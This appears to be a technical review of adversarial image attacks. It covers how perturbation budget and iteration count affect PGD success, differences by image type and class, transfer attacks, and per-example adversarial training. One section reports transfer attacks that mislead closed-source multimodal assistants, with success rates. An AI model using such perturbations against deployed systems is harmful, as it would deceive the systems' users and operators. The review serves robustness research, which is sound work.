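Drift also helps predict the outcome for individual images. Of the 21,636 cases in which an image survived 10 steps, 7,896 failed by step 200. Drift minus the remaining margin, both measured after 10 steps, was higher for a randomly chosen failure than for a randomly chosen survivor 82% of the time.

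### What drift measures

Most drift comes from movement perpendicular to the original gradient. Huang and colleagues saved the perturbations for 100 images on each of six encoders and split each perturbation into parts parallel and perpendicular to that gradient. Drift had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the drop in margin that came from the perpendicular part. Images that survived 10 steps and later failed had typically moved 0.93ε in the perpendicular direction within those 10 steps, compared with 0.56ε for images that survived both attacks. This fits the quadratic analysis, in which the nearest adversarial example lies off the gradient line.

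Even within one model, the gradient turns faster for some images than for others. Durgule measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients at the first PGD step, where 1 means the direction didn't change. On the Fashion-MNIST copy trained at ε = 0.1, the similarity averaged 0.76 across images, with a standard deviation of 0.21. On the copy trained at ε = 0.2, it averaged 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The second copy was still more robust, so a turning gradient doesn't by itself make an image fragile. Greater slack could explain the second copy's robustness, but Durgule didn't measure slack.

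Further training can change slack and drift separately. Huang and colleagues compared two training penalties on Swin-B. The first, which made the loss more linear around each image, lowered median drift by 1.02 but also lowered median slack by 0.60, and survival after 50 steps rose by only 7.5 points. The second, which penalized drift while protecting slack, lowered drift by just 0.54 but left slack almost unchanged, and survival rose by 25.7 points. Reducing the benefit of extra iterations therefore has limited value if it also brings the boundary closer.

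### Small ε and other limits

The perturbation budgets in this study are very small. In the ℓ∞ tests, ε was 0.375 of one brightness level, less than the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image can store, and less than a tenth of the usual 4 levels for ImageNet. Huang and colleagues chose such values because larger ones left too few survivors to compare. They also varied ε:

| ε (levels) | Median survival, 10 steps | Median survival, 100 steps | Correlation of drift with later loss |
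|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 66.7% | 56.1% | 0.84 |
| 0.375 | 48.7% | 33.9% | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 33.4% | 17.8% | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 15.1% | 4.7% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 6.2% | 1.3% | 0.39 |

At one level, 10 steps break about 94% of the images on the median encoder, so a longer attack can break few more. In terms of the decomposition, raising ε has lowered λ until most images resemble A.

The results are therefore compatible with Doldo and colleagues' finding that PGD usually needs about three steps on the images it breaks. Their ε was 4 or 8 levels, and their median excludes images on which the attack failed. Even at the small ε of the main tests, the 10-step attack broke about two-thirds of the images broken by either it or the 200-step attack. The number of steps matters most for the remaining third, and ε determines the size of that group.

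None of the 42 encoders had adversarial training. Huang and colleagues separately tested robust versions of four architectures at the same ℓ2 bound, and survival didn't fall between 10 and 200 steps for any of them. Median slack was 4 to 39 higher than on the ordinary versions, so at this ε the attack stayed far from the boundary on most images. Extra iterations could still matter against robust models at a larger ε, because an image with λ = 5 at ε = 0.25 has λ = 1 at ε = 1.25, where a little drift could decide the outcome.

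The fixed rival class is a smaller problem. An image can count as a survivor because its correct class still scores higher than that rival, even if the model now assigns the image to a third class. When Huang and colleagues instead used the strongest rival at each attacked image, the correlation between drift and later loss was 0.80, almost the same as before. The choice of rival therefore has little effect on the ranking of the encoders, although it can change the result for an individual image.

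## Differences between image types, source classes and target classes

Margin, gradient and curvature explain why one image needs a larger ε or more iterations than another, but an attacker has to run the model to measure them. Choosing settings would be easier if these differences followed visible categories, such as image type (X-rays or tissue slides) or class (cats or ships).

### X-rays and tissue slides

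Kovalev and Voynov (2019), in *Influence of Control Parameters and the Size of Biomedical Image Datasets*, ran PGD on eight medical classification tasks, four with chest X-rays and four with microscope images of tissue. The tasks included detecting tuberculosis, predicting a patient's age group and detecting breast cancer. Each task had its own Inception v3 network. They tested ten values of ε from 0.02 to 0.20, or about 5 to 51 levels on a 0–255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

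On seven of the eight tasks, the success rate rose with ε, though it tended to rise less on histology images. As the iteration count increased, the success rate levelled off on six tasks but was still rising on the other two, so a count that suited most tasks was too low for these two. The networks and the number of classes also differed between tasks, so the images may not be the reason for these differences.

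On the eighth task, separating normal aortas from rotated ones, a larger ε lowered the success rate. A larger ε still allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the search must have got worse. Kovalev and Voynov suggest that the attack may "overstep" the wrong class because its learning rate (the multiplier that scales each step) is fixed. For example, if a model errs only when one pixel changes by 3 to 9 levels, a step of 4 levels succeeds but a step of 12 overshoots that range.

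This explanation requires a larger ε to produce longer steps, which depends on how the attack uses ε. The published update is unusual:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta\,\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(\nabla_x\, y_p(x_k)\big)$$

Here η is the learning rate and y_p is apparently the probability of the predicted class. The formula clips the gradient, whereas PGD clips the total perturbation. If the formula is taken literally, each step can change a pixel by up to ηε, so ε limits the step size and the total change over N steps can reach Nηε. Raising ε could then make the steps up to ten times longer, which would make overstepping plausible.

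If the code instead clipped the total perturbation, as in ordinary PGD, raising ε would lengthen a step only where the projection had been shortening it. Overstepping would then require a very large learning rate, and Kovalev and Voynov don't report the rate they used, so the question is open. They used the same rate for all eight tasks, but it could still have been too large for only one network, because gradients differ in size between networks. Repeating the aorta test with steps proportional to ε, and keeping the best point of each run, would show whether the aorta images are unusual.

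Kovalev and Voynov also grouped the images by the network's confidence in its original prediction. Attacks succeeded far less often when confidence exceeded 0.95, most clearly on two of the histology tasks. Kovalev and Voynov suggest that a confidently classified image is surrounded by a larger region of its own class. The grouping makes this drop in success look sharper. With two classes, a confidence of p corresponds to a margin of log(p/(1 − p)), so the group from 0.90 to 0.95 covers margins from 2.2 to 2.9, while the top group covers every margin above 2.9.

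The attack may also have contributed. The gradient of a two-class probability contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at a confidence of 0.6 and 0.0099 at 0.99. With a fixed learning rate and no clipping, the first step would change an image classified at 0.99 about 24 times less than one classified at 0.6, other things being equal. The attack may have failed on some confident images because it barely changed them, in which case it could have succeeded with more iterations or sign steps.

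### Easy and hard source images

The choice of images can change an attack's measured strength even within one dataset. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, used the 19,025 ImageNet validation images that seven networks all classified correctly. They attacked each image on one network and tested whether the result also fooled another, so their success rates measure transfer. They used PGD, with 50 iterations and an ε of 38 levels, and two other attacks.

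They then drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 images each. Between the highest and lowest samples, the success rate differed by up to 12.5 percentage points, the average ℓ2 perturbation by 1.01 and the average ℓ∞ perturbation by 0.03, or about 8 levels.

These are differences between extremes, and chance alone would produce most of the gap in success rate. At a success rate of 34%, the rate measured on samples of 1,000 images has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so the highest and lowest of 10,000 samples should be about 11 points apart. Two samples picked at random would typically differ by only a point or two.

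Selecting images by how confidently a network classifies them makes a much larger difference. Ozbulak and colleagues ranked the images by the ratio of the second-highest class probability to the highest. The negative logarithm of this ratio is the margin, so a low ratio means a large margin. The table gives the PGD success rates, with the average ℓ∞ perturbation in brackets.

| Attacked network → tested network | All images | Tenth with the lowest ratio | Tenth with the highest ratio |
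|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L → AlexNet | 34.2% (20 levels) | 1.7% (31 levels) | 88.2% (13 levels) |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | 33.6% (15 levels) | 5.4% (23 levels) | 75.4% (10 levels) |
| ViT-L → ViT-B | 67.2% (18 levels) | 52.6% (18 levels) | 86.0% (10 levels) |

The perturbation sizes cover only successful attacks, which were capped at 38 levels, so they understate how much more perturbation the hard images need. Other images hardly require an attack. Random noise or a change in contrast, within the same limit, was enough to make at least one network misclassify about half of the 19,025 images.

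### Robust accuracy by class

An image's class, unlike its margin, can be seen without running the model, and robust accuracy differs greatly between classes. In *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025) attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 20-step PGD. The network still classified 71.9% of ships correctly but only 21.2% of cats.

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, report similar gaps under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255:

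| Dataset and network | Average robust accuracy | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 52.5% | 23.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 with generated training images | 63.3% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct ResNet-18 | 22.8% | 1.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 31.3% | 0.0% |

The last two figures for the worst class are less reliable. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, has 50, so the lowest figure among 100 or 200 classes is partly due to chance.

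The gap between average and worst-class robust accuracy remains under a stronger attack. On the WRN-34-10 network, replacing 20-step PGD with AutoAttack lowered average robust accuracy by 2.8 points and worst-class accuracy by 3.9. On a second version of the network, both fell by 3.0 points. The worst class was already far behind under 20-step PGD, which suggests that most of its images can be misclassified with a smaller ε, not just in fewer iterations.

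The measured gap between classes depends on ε. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, ran 40-step PGD at ε = 0.03 on two ImageNet networks. The normally trained network misclassified 94% of the images, and its error rate had a standard deviation of 4.7 points across classes. The adversarially trained one misclassified 70%, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points. Measured differences between classes shrink when ε is large enough for the attack to succeed on nearly every image, and they would also shrink if ε were so small that the attack almost never succeeded.

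On CIFAR-10, the same classes tend to be the least robust across models. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compared 17 models trained to resist ℓ2 attacks. Cats were the least robust class in 13 models and dogs in the other four, while automobiles were the most robust in ten. Because the models had different training methods, Shah and colleagues attribute the pattern to the data, including the visual similarity of cats and dogs.

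Each image's score is the gap between the probabilities of the correct class and its strongest rival, multiplied by √(π/2). This is meant to give a guaranteed lower bound on the ℓ2 perturbation needed, without running an attack. On the model with the highest robust accuracy, the average score was 0.616 for automobiles and 0.283 for cats. The scores depend heavily on how confident a model is, so comparing classes within one model is safer than comparing models. For example, a model with a score of 0.105 has a higher robust accuracy (73.7%) than one with a score of 0.222 (66.4%).

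Even when class averages differ widely, much of the variation is within classes. In the results of Zhi and colleagues, 72% of the ships and 21% of the cats survived. If we pick one cat and one ship at random, there is a 57% chance that only the ship survives and a 6% chance that only the cat does. In the other 37% of cases, both survive or both fail. Class accounts for about 26% of the variance in survival for cats and ships together. If these two classes have the lowest and highest survival rates, the share across all ten classes is no higher.

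Even a separate ε for each class would therefore be too small for some images in the class and larger than necessary for others. The distances within a class may also vary much more than one would infer from survival rates at a single ε.

### Why similar classes are easy to confuse

If a model correctly classifies a cat image and a dog image that are a distance d apart, the label must change somewhere on the straight line between them, so at least one of the two images has an ε* of at most d/2. This limits how robust any model can be when images of two classes are very close together. But ordinary photographs of different classes are usually much further apart than twice the usual ε, so similarity in the features the network computes matters most.

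Zhi and colleagues projected the outputs of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's second-to-last layer onto a plane. Cats lay close to dogs, birds and deer, and far from automobiles and trucks, although such projections can distort the distances between classes. When they attacked an adversarially trained network, most of the confusion was among cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs. The attack was untargeted, so it tended to push images into whichever wrong class was easiest to reach.

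ImageNet has many classes that closely resemble one another. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, examined 289,244 adversarial examples that fooled a network other than the one used to make them. Of those made from images of dogs and other canines, 84.6% received the label of another canine, compared with about 13% if the wrong labels were random. For birds, the share was 71.4%, compared with 6% if the labels were random. Of all the examples, 71% were assigned to one of the five classes that the network had ranked highest for the original image.

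Classifiers are usually more robust when classes are further apart, but not always. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), classifiers for three datasets with 11 categories each were more robust when the distance between categories was larger relative to the distance within them. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compares altered versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy generally rose with the distance between classes, but the original MNIST was slightly more robust than a smoothed version whose classes were further apart.

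### Source and target classes

For a targeted attack, each wrong class t has its own minimum distance:

$$\varepsilon^{*}(x,t) = \min\{\,\|\delta\| : \text{the model assigns } x+\delta \text{ to class } t\,\}$$

*JMA* (Tondi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition with the ℓ2 norm. The untargeted distance ε*(x) is the smallest of these values over all wrong classes, so a targeted attack may need a much larger perturbation than an untargeted one.

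Suppose an image's correct class has a score of 10, a similar class has 9 and a very different class has 0. If the gap to the similar class closes by 0.1 per level, the two scores are equal after 10 levels. The gap to the different class may close faster, say by 0.4 per level, because that class and the correct one depend on different features, but closing it would still take 25 levels. An attack targeting the different class may need even more, because the target must also outscore the similar class and every other class.

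The least likely class is usually a hard target because it starts with the lowest score and so has the largest gap to close. Kurakin and colleagues point out that it is also usually very different from the correct class, as an aeroplane is from a dog. Their least-likely-class attack still left far fewer images correctly classified than the untargeted one. An attack can lower accuracy without reaching its target, because any wrong label counts as an error and an image pushed towards "aeroplane" can end up in some third class.

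Other studies also found that the combination of source and target matters. In *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), a targeted attack turned a Siamese cat into a tiger, but getting comparable results with a car as the target was much harder. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a similar pattern for radio signals. In targeted PGD attacks on a classifier of 24 signal types, some sources and some targets were much easier than others.

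The clearest figures are for handwritten digits. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018) gives these success rates for 1,135 images of the digit 1:

| Target digit | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.1% | 3% | 85.6% | 97% |

Averaged over all targets, 1 was among the three most vulnerable source digits, but the attack almost never turned it into a 0. This may be partly due to how closely digits resemble each other. The attack sets one pixel at a time to full brightness, while PGD can change every pixel slightly. PGD might therefore give a different ranking of source digits by vulnerability.

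Because averages can hide such pairs, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines the risk of a targeted attack separately for one source-target pair, for one target across all sources, and for all pairs together. The two broader measures give every class equal weight, so common classes don't dominate them.

Success rate and perturbation size can also mislead when read separately. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) measures both for every pair of digits, using an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. The attack reaches its limit more often on pairs that need large changes, and the average perturbation leaves out these failures. The paper therefore combines the two measures in a "hardness" score, the area under the curve of average perturbation against success rate. The source-selection study by Ozbulak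 and colleagues has a related problem. When an attack failed to reach a randomly chosen target, they tried another, up to five times per image, so their results give little information about the hardest pairs.

None of these figures gives the smallest ε or the number of iterations that PGD needs for each pair of classes, and such measurements seem scarce. The nearest equivalent is DDN's ImageNet test, where reaching the hardest of 100 targets took an ℓ2 perturbation almost four times as large as an untargeted attack needed. That ratio is only a rough guide because it compares a mean with a median.

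## When the attack is built on one model and used on another

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes gradients on one model, the surrogate, and uses the finished image against a second model. Each iteration raises the surrogate's loss, but it helps against the second model only if the same change to the image also raises that model's loss.

Two linear classifiers show how this changes the trade-off between ε and iterations. Suppose an ℓ∞ attack pushes every pixel value by ε in the direction that is worst for the surrogate. Let w be the second model's weights, and let a be the share of ‖w‖₁ that belongs to pixel values on which the two models' weights have the same sign. The second model's margin then falls by

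$$\varepsilon\,(2a-1)\,\|w\|_1$$

With a margin of 0.5 and ‖w‖₁ = 0.05, an attack on the second model itself needs 10 levels. If a = 0.8, the transferred attack needs 16.7. One full step already gives the best perturbation for the surrogate, so more iterations can't lower this figure, but a larger ε can make up the difference. (If a is 0.5 or less, no ε is enough.)

On real networks, later iterations do change the perturbation. Huang and colleagues found that most of the gain over a single step comes from movement perpendicular to the original gradient, and the second model may not curve the same way in those directions. The extra steps may then exploit peculiarities of the surrogate, which researchers call overfitting. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compares the surrogate to a training set and the second model to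 a test set.

### Early results on Inception networks

The idea of overfitting came from untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) built adversarial examples on each of four surrogate networks and tested them on seven networks. The plain iterative attack fooled the surrogate on at least 98.6% of images, far more often than FGSM did, but it fooled the second model less often than FGSM in 22 of the 24 pairs of surrogate and second model.

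They added momentum to improve transfer. The attack keeps a running sum of the gradients from all steps so far, each scaled to the same size, and uses the sign of that sum to set the direction of each step. Gradient components that keep changing sign tend to cancel, while stable ones add up. With momentum, the iterative attack transferred better than FGSM in all 24 combinations.

Yin and colleagues ran similar attacks with ten iterations and ε = 16 levels. The table gives both papers' success rates on Inception v4 for examples built on Inception v3.

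| Attack | Dong and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 28.2% | 32.1% |
| Iterative, from the original image | 22.8% | 27.5% |
| Iterative, from a random start | – | 18.9% |
| Iterative, with momentum | 48.8% | 54.3% |

Yin and colleagues also varied the iteration count from 1 to 20 at the same ε. They report that success on Inception v4 fell as the count rose, both with and without momentum. With momentum, however, the rate must rise before it falls, because one step is identical to FGSM, which succeeded on 32.1% of images, and ten steps succeeded on 54.3%. When they held the count at ten and raised ε from 1 to 30 levels, success on the second model rose steadily.

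The step size may also contribute to the fall, along with overfitting. Both papers set it to ε/N, so a value changes by the full ε only if all N steps move it in the same direction. A single step changes almost every value by ε, but ten smaller steps leave some values short of it. This hardly matters on the surrogate but may matter on a second model that needs a larger perturbation.

The random-start result fits this explanation. If that attack also used steps of ε/10, its values would end on average only 0.75ε in the favourable direction, even if every step moved them that way. The attack still fooled the surrogate on 99.8% of images, but it had the lowest transfer rate in the table. Momentum may also help partly because it makes steps agree more often, so that more values reach the bound.

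### Targeted attacks that need hundreds of iterations

More iterations can improve the transfer of targeted attacks. According to a 2021 review described in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), earlier work had made targeted transfer look harder than it is by stopping after a few iterations. With enough iterations, even the conventional iterative attack transferred well when combined with simple transfer methods. Replacing cross-entropy with a loss that just raises the target class's score greatly improved the results.

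*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports success rates for this score-based loss on 1,000 images and all 12 pairings of four ImageNet networks. On the easiest pairing, the rate was 31.4% after 20 iterations, 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. On a much harder one, it was 3.1%, 8.6% and 10.9%. On every pairing, the rate rose between 20 and 100 iterations and again between 100 and 300, when it reached between 2.3 and 5 times its value after 20.

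These results don't contradict the early ones, because the attacks differ in several ways, including their goal. A single large step often produces some wrong label, but the ε search by Chen and colleagues showed on ImageNet that it seldom produces a chosen one, even on the model the attack was built on. Targeted attacks therefore have much more to gain from later iterations than untargeted ones.

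The choice of loss also matters. As the probability p that the surrogate assigns to the target class approaches 1, cross-entropy approaches zero, and its gradient with respect to the target's score shrinks in proportion to 1 − p. At p = 0.999, further iterations can reduce the loss only slightly, even though the score itself has no upper limit.

The targeted attacks also used more regularisation, which keeps an attack from relying on the surrogate's exact gradient. The attacks in *Logit Margin Matters* combined momentum with randomly resizing the image and blurring the gradient. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) adds a reward for making the surrogate's internal features similar for the attacked image and a crop of it. After 300 iterations, this improved targeted transfer for every attack it was combined with.

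Because these studies changed several factors together, they don't show how much each one contributes.

### Undefended and adversarially trained models

In later experiments, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024, *RobustBlack*) tested untargeted attacks with more iterations and a fixed step size. They built the attacks on an ordinary WideResNet-50-2 and used them on two versions of ResNet-50, one undefended and one adversarially trained. They used 5,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 16/255 in the iteration test.

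Their table of iteration counts contains pairs such as "88.79 → 10.52", which are easy to misread as a fall during the attack. The first figure is the success rate on the undefended model, and the second is the rate on the adversarially trained one at the same iteration count. The effect of iterations appears only when one compares pairs across columns, as this rearranged selection does:

| Attack | Undefended, after 10 / 20 / 50 iterations | Adversarially trained, after 10 / 20 / 50 |
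|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM (momentum) | 88.8% / 91.6% / 93.8% | 10.5% / 11.6% / 12.7% |
| TI-FGSM (blurred gradient) | 83.5% / 89.3% / 93.5% | 15.6% / 17.6% / 18.7% |
| ADMIX (mixes in other images) | 98.3% / 98.9% / 99.4% | 14.2% / 14.6% / 15.0% |
| LGV (many versions of the surrogate) | 99.7% / 99.9% / 100.0% | 15.2% / 16.6% / 16.4% |

With more iterations, success on the second model mostly rose a little and then levelled off, as it does on the attacked model. It did not collapse, even for untargeted attacks. The momentum attack improved between 10 and 20 iterations, where Yin and colleagues had seen a decline at the same ε. The step size may explain the difference. Djilani and colleagues list a fixed step of 2 levels, so ten steps could move a value by 20 levels, barely more than ε, and extra iterations gave the attack more chances to correct wrong moves. This explanation is unproven because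 the two studies also used different networks.

On the defended model, raising ε increased success much more than adding iterations did. With ten iterations of the momentum attack, the success rate was 1.5% at ε = 4/255, 3.5% at 8/255 and 10.5% at 16/255. Quadrupling ε multiplied the success rate by about seven, while using five times as many iterations at the largest ε multiplied it by only 1.2. On the undefended model, the same increase in ε raised success from 57.8% to 88.8%.

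Attacks on more strongly defended models show signs of overfitting. Djilani and colleagues tested three attacks that average gradients over altered copies of the image (ADMIX and two others) on the five most robust models in their study. In 13 of the 15 pairings of attack and model, the attack succeeded less often with 50 iterations than with 10. For example, one attack's success rate on a defended ConvNeXt-L fell from 6.6% to 5.7%. Shrinking steps can't explain these declines, so they are better evidence of overfitting than the early sweep, although each was smaller than one percentage point. On the less robust ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, all three attacks did better with 50 iterations.

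The choice of surrogate can matter more than the perturbation budget or the iteration count. Against a defended Swin-L at ε = 4/255, the momentum attack succeeded on 0.5% of images with an ordinary WideResNet-101-2 as surrogate and on 8.9% with an adversarially trained one. Raising ε to 16/255 with an ordinary surrogate increased success to only 3.4%. Against the undefended ResNet-50, the robust surrogate reduced success from 51.6% to 16.0%. Djilani and colleagues also found that the gradients of robust models align better with those of other robust models, which corresponds to a higher value of a in the linear example.

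### Multimodal models

Recent transfer attacks target multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in text. These attacks have no class labels to work with, so the attacker picks a second image and tries to make the model describe the first as if it were the second. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) used their method, FRA-Attack, to build perturbations on three open image encoders, then tested them on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. An attack counted as successful if a language model rated the similarity between the descriptions of the attacked image and the second image above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

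They varied ε and the iteration count on 100 image pairs, with a step size of 1/255. Arranged as a grid, the average success rates over the three models are:

| ε | 50 iterations | 100 iterations | 300 iterations | 500 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | – | – | 4.0% | – |
| 8/255 | – | – | 28.3% | – |
| 16/255 | 29.0% | 48.7% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 80.0% | – |

Doubling ε from 8/255 to 16/255 more than doubled the success rate. Running more iterations also raised it a lot, up to 300 iterations. The gain after that was 2.3 percentage points, or seven of 300 judgements, which is too few to distinguish from chance. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the attack has nearly converged by 300 iterations at their default ε.

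Yuan and colleagues changed one setting at a time, so nine of the 16 cells are empty and the sweep doesn't measure how ε and the iteration count interact. We can't tell from it whether 500 iterations at 8/255 would recover much of what the smaller ε loses, or whether 100 would be enough at 32/255.

Momentum still matters in this setting, since removing it at the default ε and iteration count lowered average success from 60.0% to 38.0%. FRA-Attack also filters out the fine-grained part of the gradient, which Yuan and colleagues regard as specific to the surrogate. In a test on six models, the filter raised average success from 62.8% to 69.0%, but the strongest version lowered it to 53.5%, so too much filtering hurts transfer.

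A small but complete grid is available for another attack, PRAFAttack. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, ran it on 1,000 image pairs and averaged the results over six open multimodal models:

| ε | 300 iterations | 600 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| 16/255 | 61.6% | 66.8% |

Doubling the iterations added 2.5 points at the smaller ε and 5.2 at the larger one, while doubling ε added about 40 points at either iteration count. On these models, doubling the iterations did not make up for halving ε. Two values of each setting are too few to trace the whole trade-off, and gains may continue past 600 iterations, since Shahgir and colleagues note that earlier work on PRAFAttack found gains even after 1,000.

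Success rates from different multimodal studies are hard to compare because they depend on the judge as well as the attack. When Shahgir and colleagues used two language models to judge the same descriptions from a stronger version of PRAFAttack, the success rate was 72.6% with one judge and 82.4% with the other. The choice of source images also affects transfer rates, as it does for classifiers.

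### Learned starting points and smaller ε

In their main experiment, Shahgir and colleagues replace some of the iterations with a trained network, SPARK, which generates a starting perturbation for each new image pair. From this start, PRAFAttack reached 63.4% success at ε = 16/255 after 50 iterations, compared with 61.6% after 300 iterations from a random start. The advantage shrank with more computation but remained after 600 iterations, when the success rates were 70.2% with SPARK and 66.8% from a random start.

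The iteration count doesn't include the training of SPARK, which took as much computation as about 230,000 of the 300-iteration attacks. An attacker using 50 iterations per image instead of 300 would have to process roughly 280,000 images to save as much computation as the training used.

SPARK can itself overfit to the surrogate models. It refines each perturbation in four rounds, using the same network each time. A larger version, with a separate network for each round, achieved a lower loss on the surrogates, even for images outside the training set, but its success rate on other models was 50.8%, compared with 53.4% for the shared network. The larger version had therefore adapted to the surrogates, not just to its training images.

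Perturbations that SPARK learned for one ε also lost most of their effect at a smaller one. Shahgir and colleagues took the generator trained at 16/255, which succeeded on 53.4% of pairs without further optimisation, and tried three ways of fitting its output within 8/255:

| How the perturbation met the 8/255 limit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Halving the finished perturbation | 2.6% |
| Clipping the finished perturbation | 3.8% |
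| Clipping after every round | 5.3% |
| Training a new generator at 8/255 | 22.1% |

A smaller ε makes any attack harder, so the fair comparison is with the generator trained at 8/255, which did at least four times as well as any shrunken version. On a linear model, halving the best perturbation for 16/255 would give the best one for 8/255, so the result suggests that the useful pattern itself changes with ε. This may not apply equally to perturbations optimised for one image at a time, which Shahgir and colleagues did not try to shrink.

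The retrained generator also provided better starting points at the smaller ε of 8/255. Starting from its proposals, PRAFAttack reached 25.4% after 300 iterations, about the same as the 25.0% it reached after 600 iterations from a random start.

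## Training with a separate budget or iteration count for each example

Adversarial training runs an attack inside every training step, so the choice of ε and iteration count also affects the finished model. The standard version, from Mądry and colleagues, looks for network parameters θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

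Adversarial training uses PGD to approximate the inner maximum, usually with the same settings for every image. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8 levels with ten steps of 2 levels.

### Why one ε can be too large and too small

*CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two groups of points that a straight line can separate with a margin of 1.75 units on each side. Adversarial training at ε = 1 finds a nearly optimal line. At ε = 4, no line can classify every perturbed point correctly, so training gives up on some points and finds a much worse line. On a CIFAR-10 network, raising the training ε from 0.01 to 0.03 (on a 0–1 scale) lowered test accuracy under attack at 0.01 from 69.8% to 66.0%, even though accuracy on the attacked training images stayed above 99%.

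*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) explains how the effect of a fixed ε on an image depends on the image's minimum distance ε*. If ε is below ε*, lowering the worst loss inside the ball raises a lower bound on ε*. If ε is above ε*, the same training step raises only an upper bound, so the decision boundary may move closer to the image. On CIFAR-10, training at ε = 24 levels failed, with only 10.9% accuracy on clean images. Increasing ε from zero to 24 over the first 50 epochs (passes through the training set) raised this to 58.4%, so part of the problem is using a large ε too early.

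The best single ε also depends on the data and the network. *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues, 2019) varied ε and the share of attacked images in each batch, and found that the settings with the highest robust accuracy differed between handwritten digits and photographed house numbers. For the house numbers, the most robust setting they found used ε = 0.049 and gave 40.0% robust accuracy and 70.9% clean accuracy. With ε = 0.032 and fewer attacked images per batch, robust accuracy was 38.3% and clean accuracy was 85.6%.

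### Rules for a separate ε

Consider two training images, one 3 levels from the decision boundary and the other 13. Suppose the attack always heads straight for the boundary, and the boundary stays still. (In real training it moves after every batch.)

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, store an ε for each image and update it once per epoch. They first choose a candidate value c:

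- If the attack fails at ε + γ, then c = ε + γ.
- If it succeeds at ε + γ but fails at ε, then c = ε.
- If it succeeds at both, then c = ε − γ.

The new value is (1 − β)ε + βc. On CIFAR-10, γ is 1.9 levels and β is 0.1, so ε changes by at most 0.19 levels per epoch. Starting from 8, the near image's ε falls to 7.81 after one epoch and eventually to 2.87. The attack fails at 2.87 but succeeds at 4.77. The far image's ε rises to 11.23. In the real experiments, the average ε settled at about 11.

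Training begins with a few epochs at a fixed ε of 8, because an untrained network's predictions are random and the rule would shrink every ε. If the network misclassifies the clean image, training uses that image without an attack. Choosing ε can take two extra attacks per image. Ten steps of 2 levels from the original image reach at most 20 levels, so ε could keep rising above 20 without making the attack stronger.

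Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training aims to increase ε* directly, up to a ceiling d_max. Each correctly classified image contributes max(0, d_max − ε*) to the objective, and each misclassified image contributes its ordinary loss. Ding and colleagues prove that lowering the loss at the shortest successful perturbation increases ε*, given a suitable step size. They approximate that perturbation by running PGD once, then using a binary search along its direction to find where the label changes. The near image trains at 3 levels. The far image trains at 13 if d_max is 32, but if d_max is 12, its ε* already exceeds the ceiling and only its clean version contributes. The version they tested also includes the clean loss on every image, because training without it made the loss so flat that PGD struggled to find the boundary.

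Customised adversarial training, from Cheng and colleagues, starts each example's ε at zero. Each attack uses a budget of ε + η, where η is about 1.3 levels, and the method keeps the increase only if the attack fails. ε never falls and can't exceed 8 levels. It would stop at 2.55 for the near image and reach 8 for the far one.

| Rule | ε for the image at 3 levels | ε for the image at 13 levels |
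|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 8 | 8 |
| Instance-adaptive | 2.87 | 11.23 |
| MMA, d_max = 32 | 3 | 13 |
| Customised | 2.55 | 8 |

Cheng and colleagues also soften the label. If an attack has pushed an image to the boundary between two classes, a good model should give each class a probability of one half, so training towards full confidence is a mistake. They replace the label y with

$$\tilde{y}_i = (1 - c\,\varepsilon_i)\,y_i + c\,\varepsilon_i\,u$$

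where u is a random set of class probabilities and c is now a constant, 10, with ε on a 0–1 scale. At 8 levels, 31% of the label's weight moves from the correct class to u. At 2.55 levels, 10% does. In their ablation, neither the separate ε nor the softened labels improved robust accuracy much alone, but the combination did.

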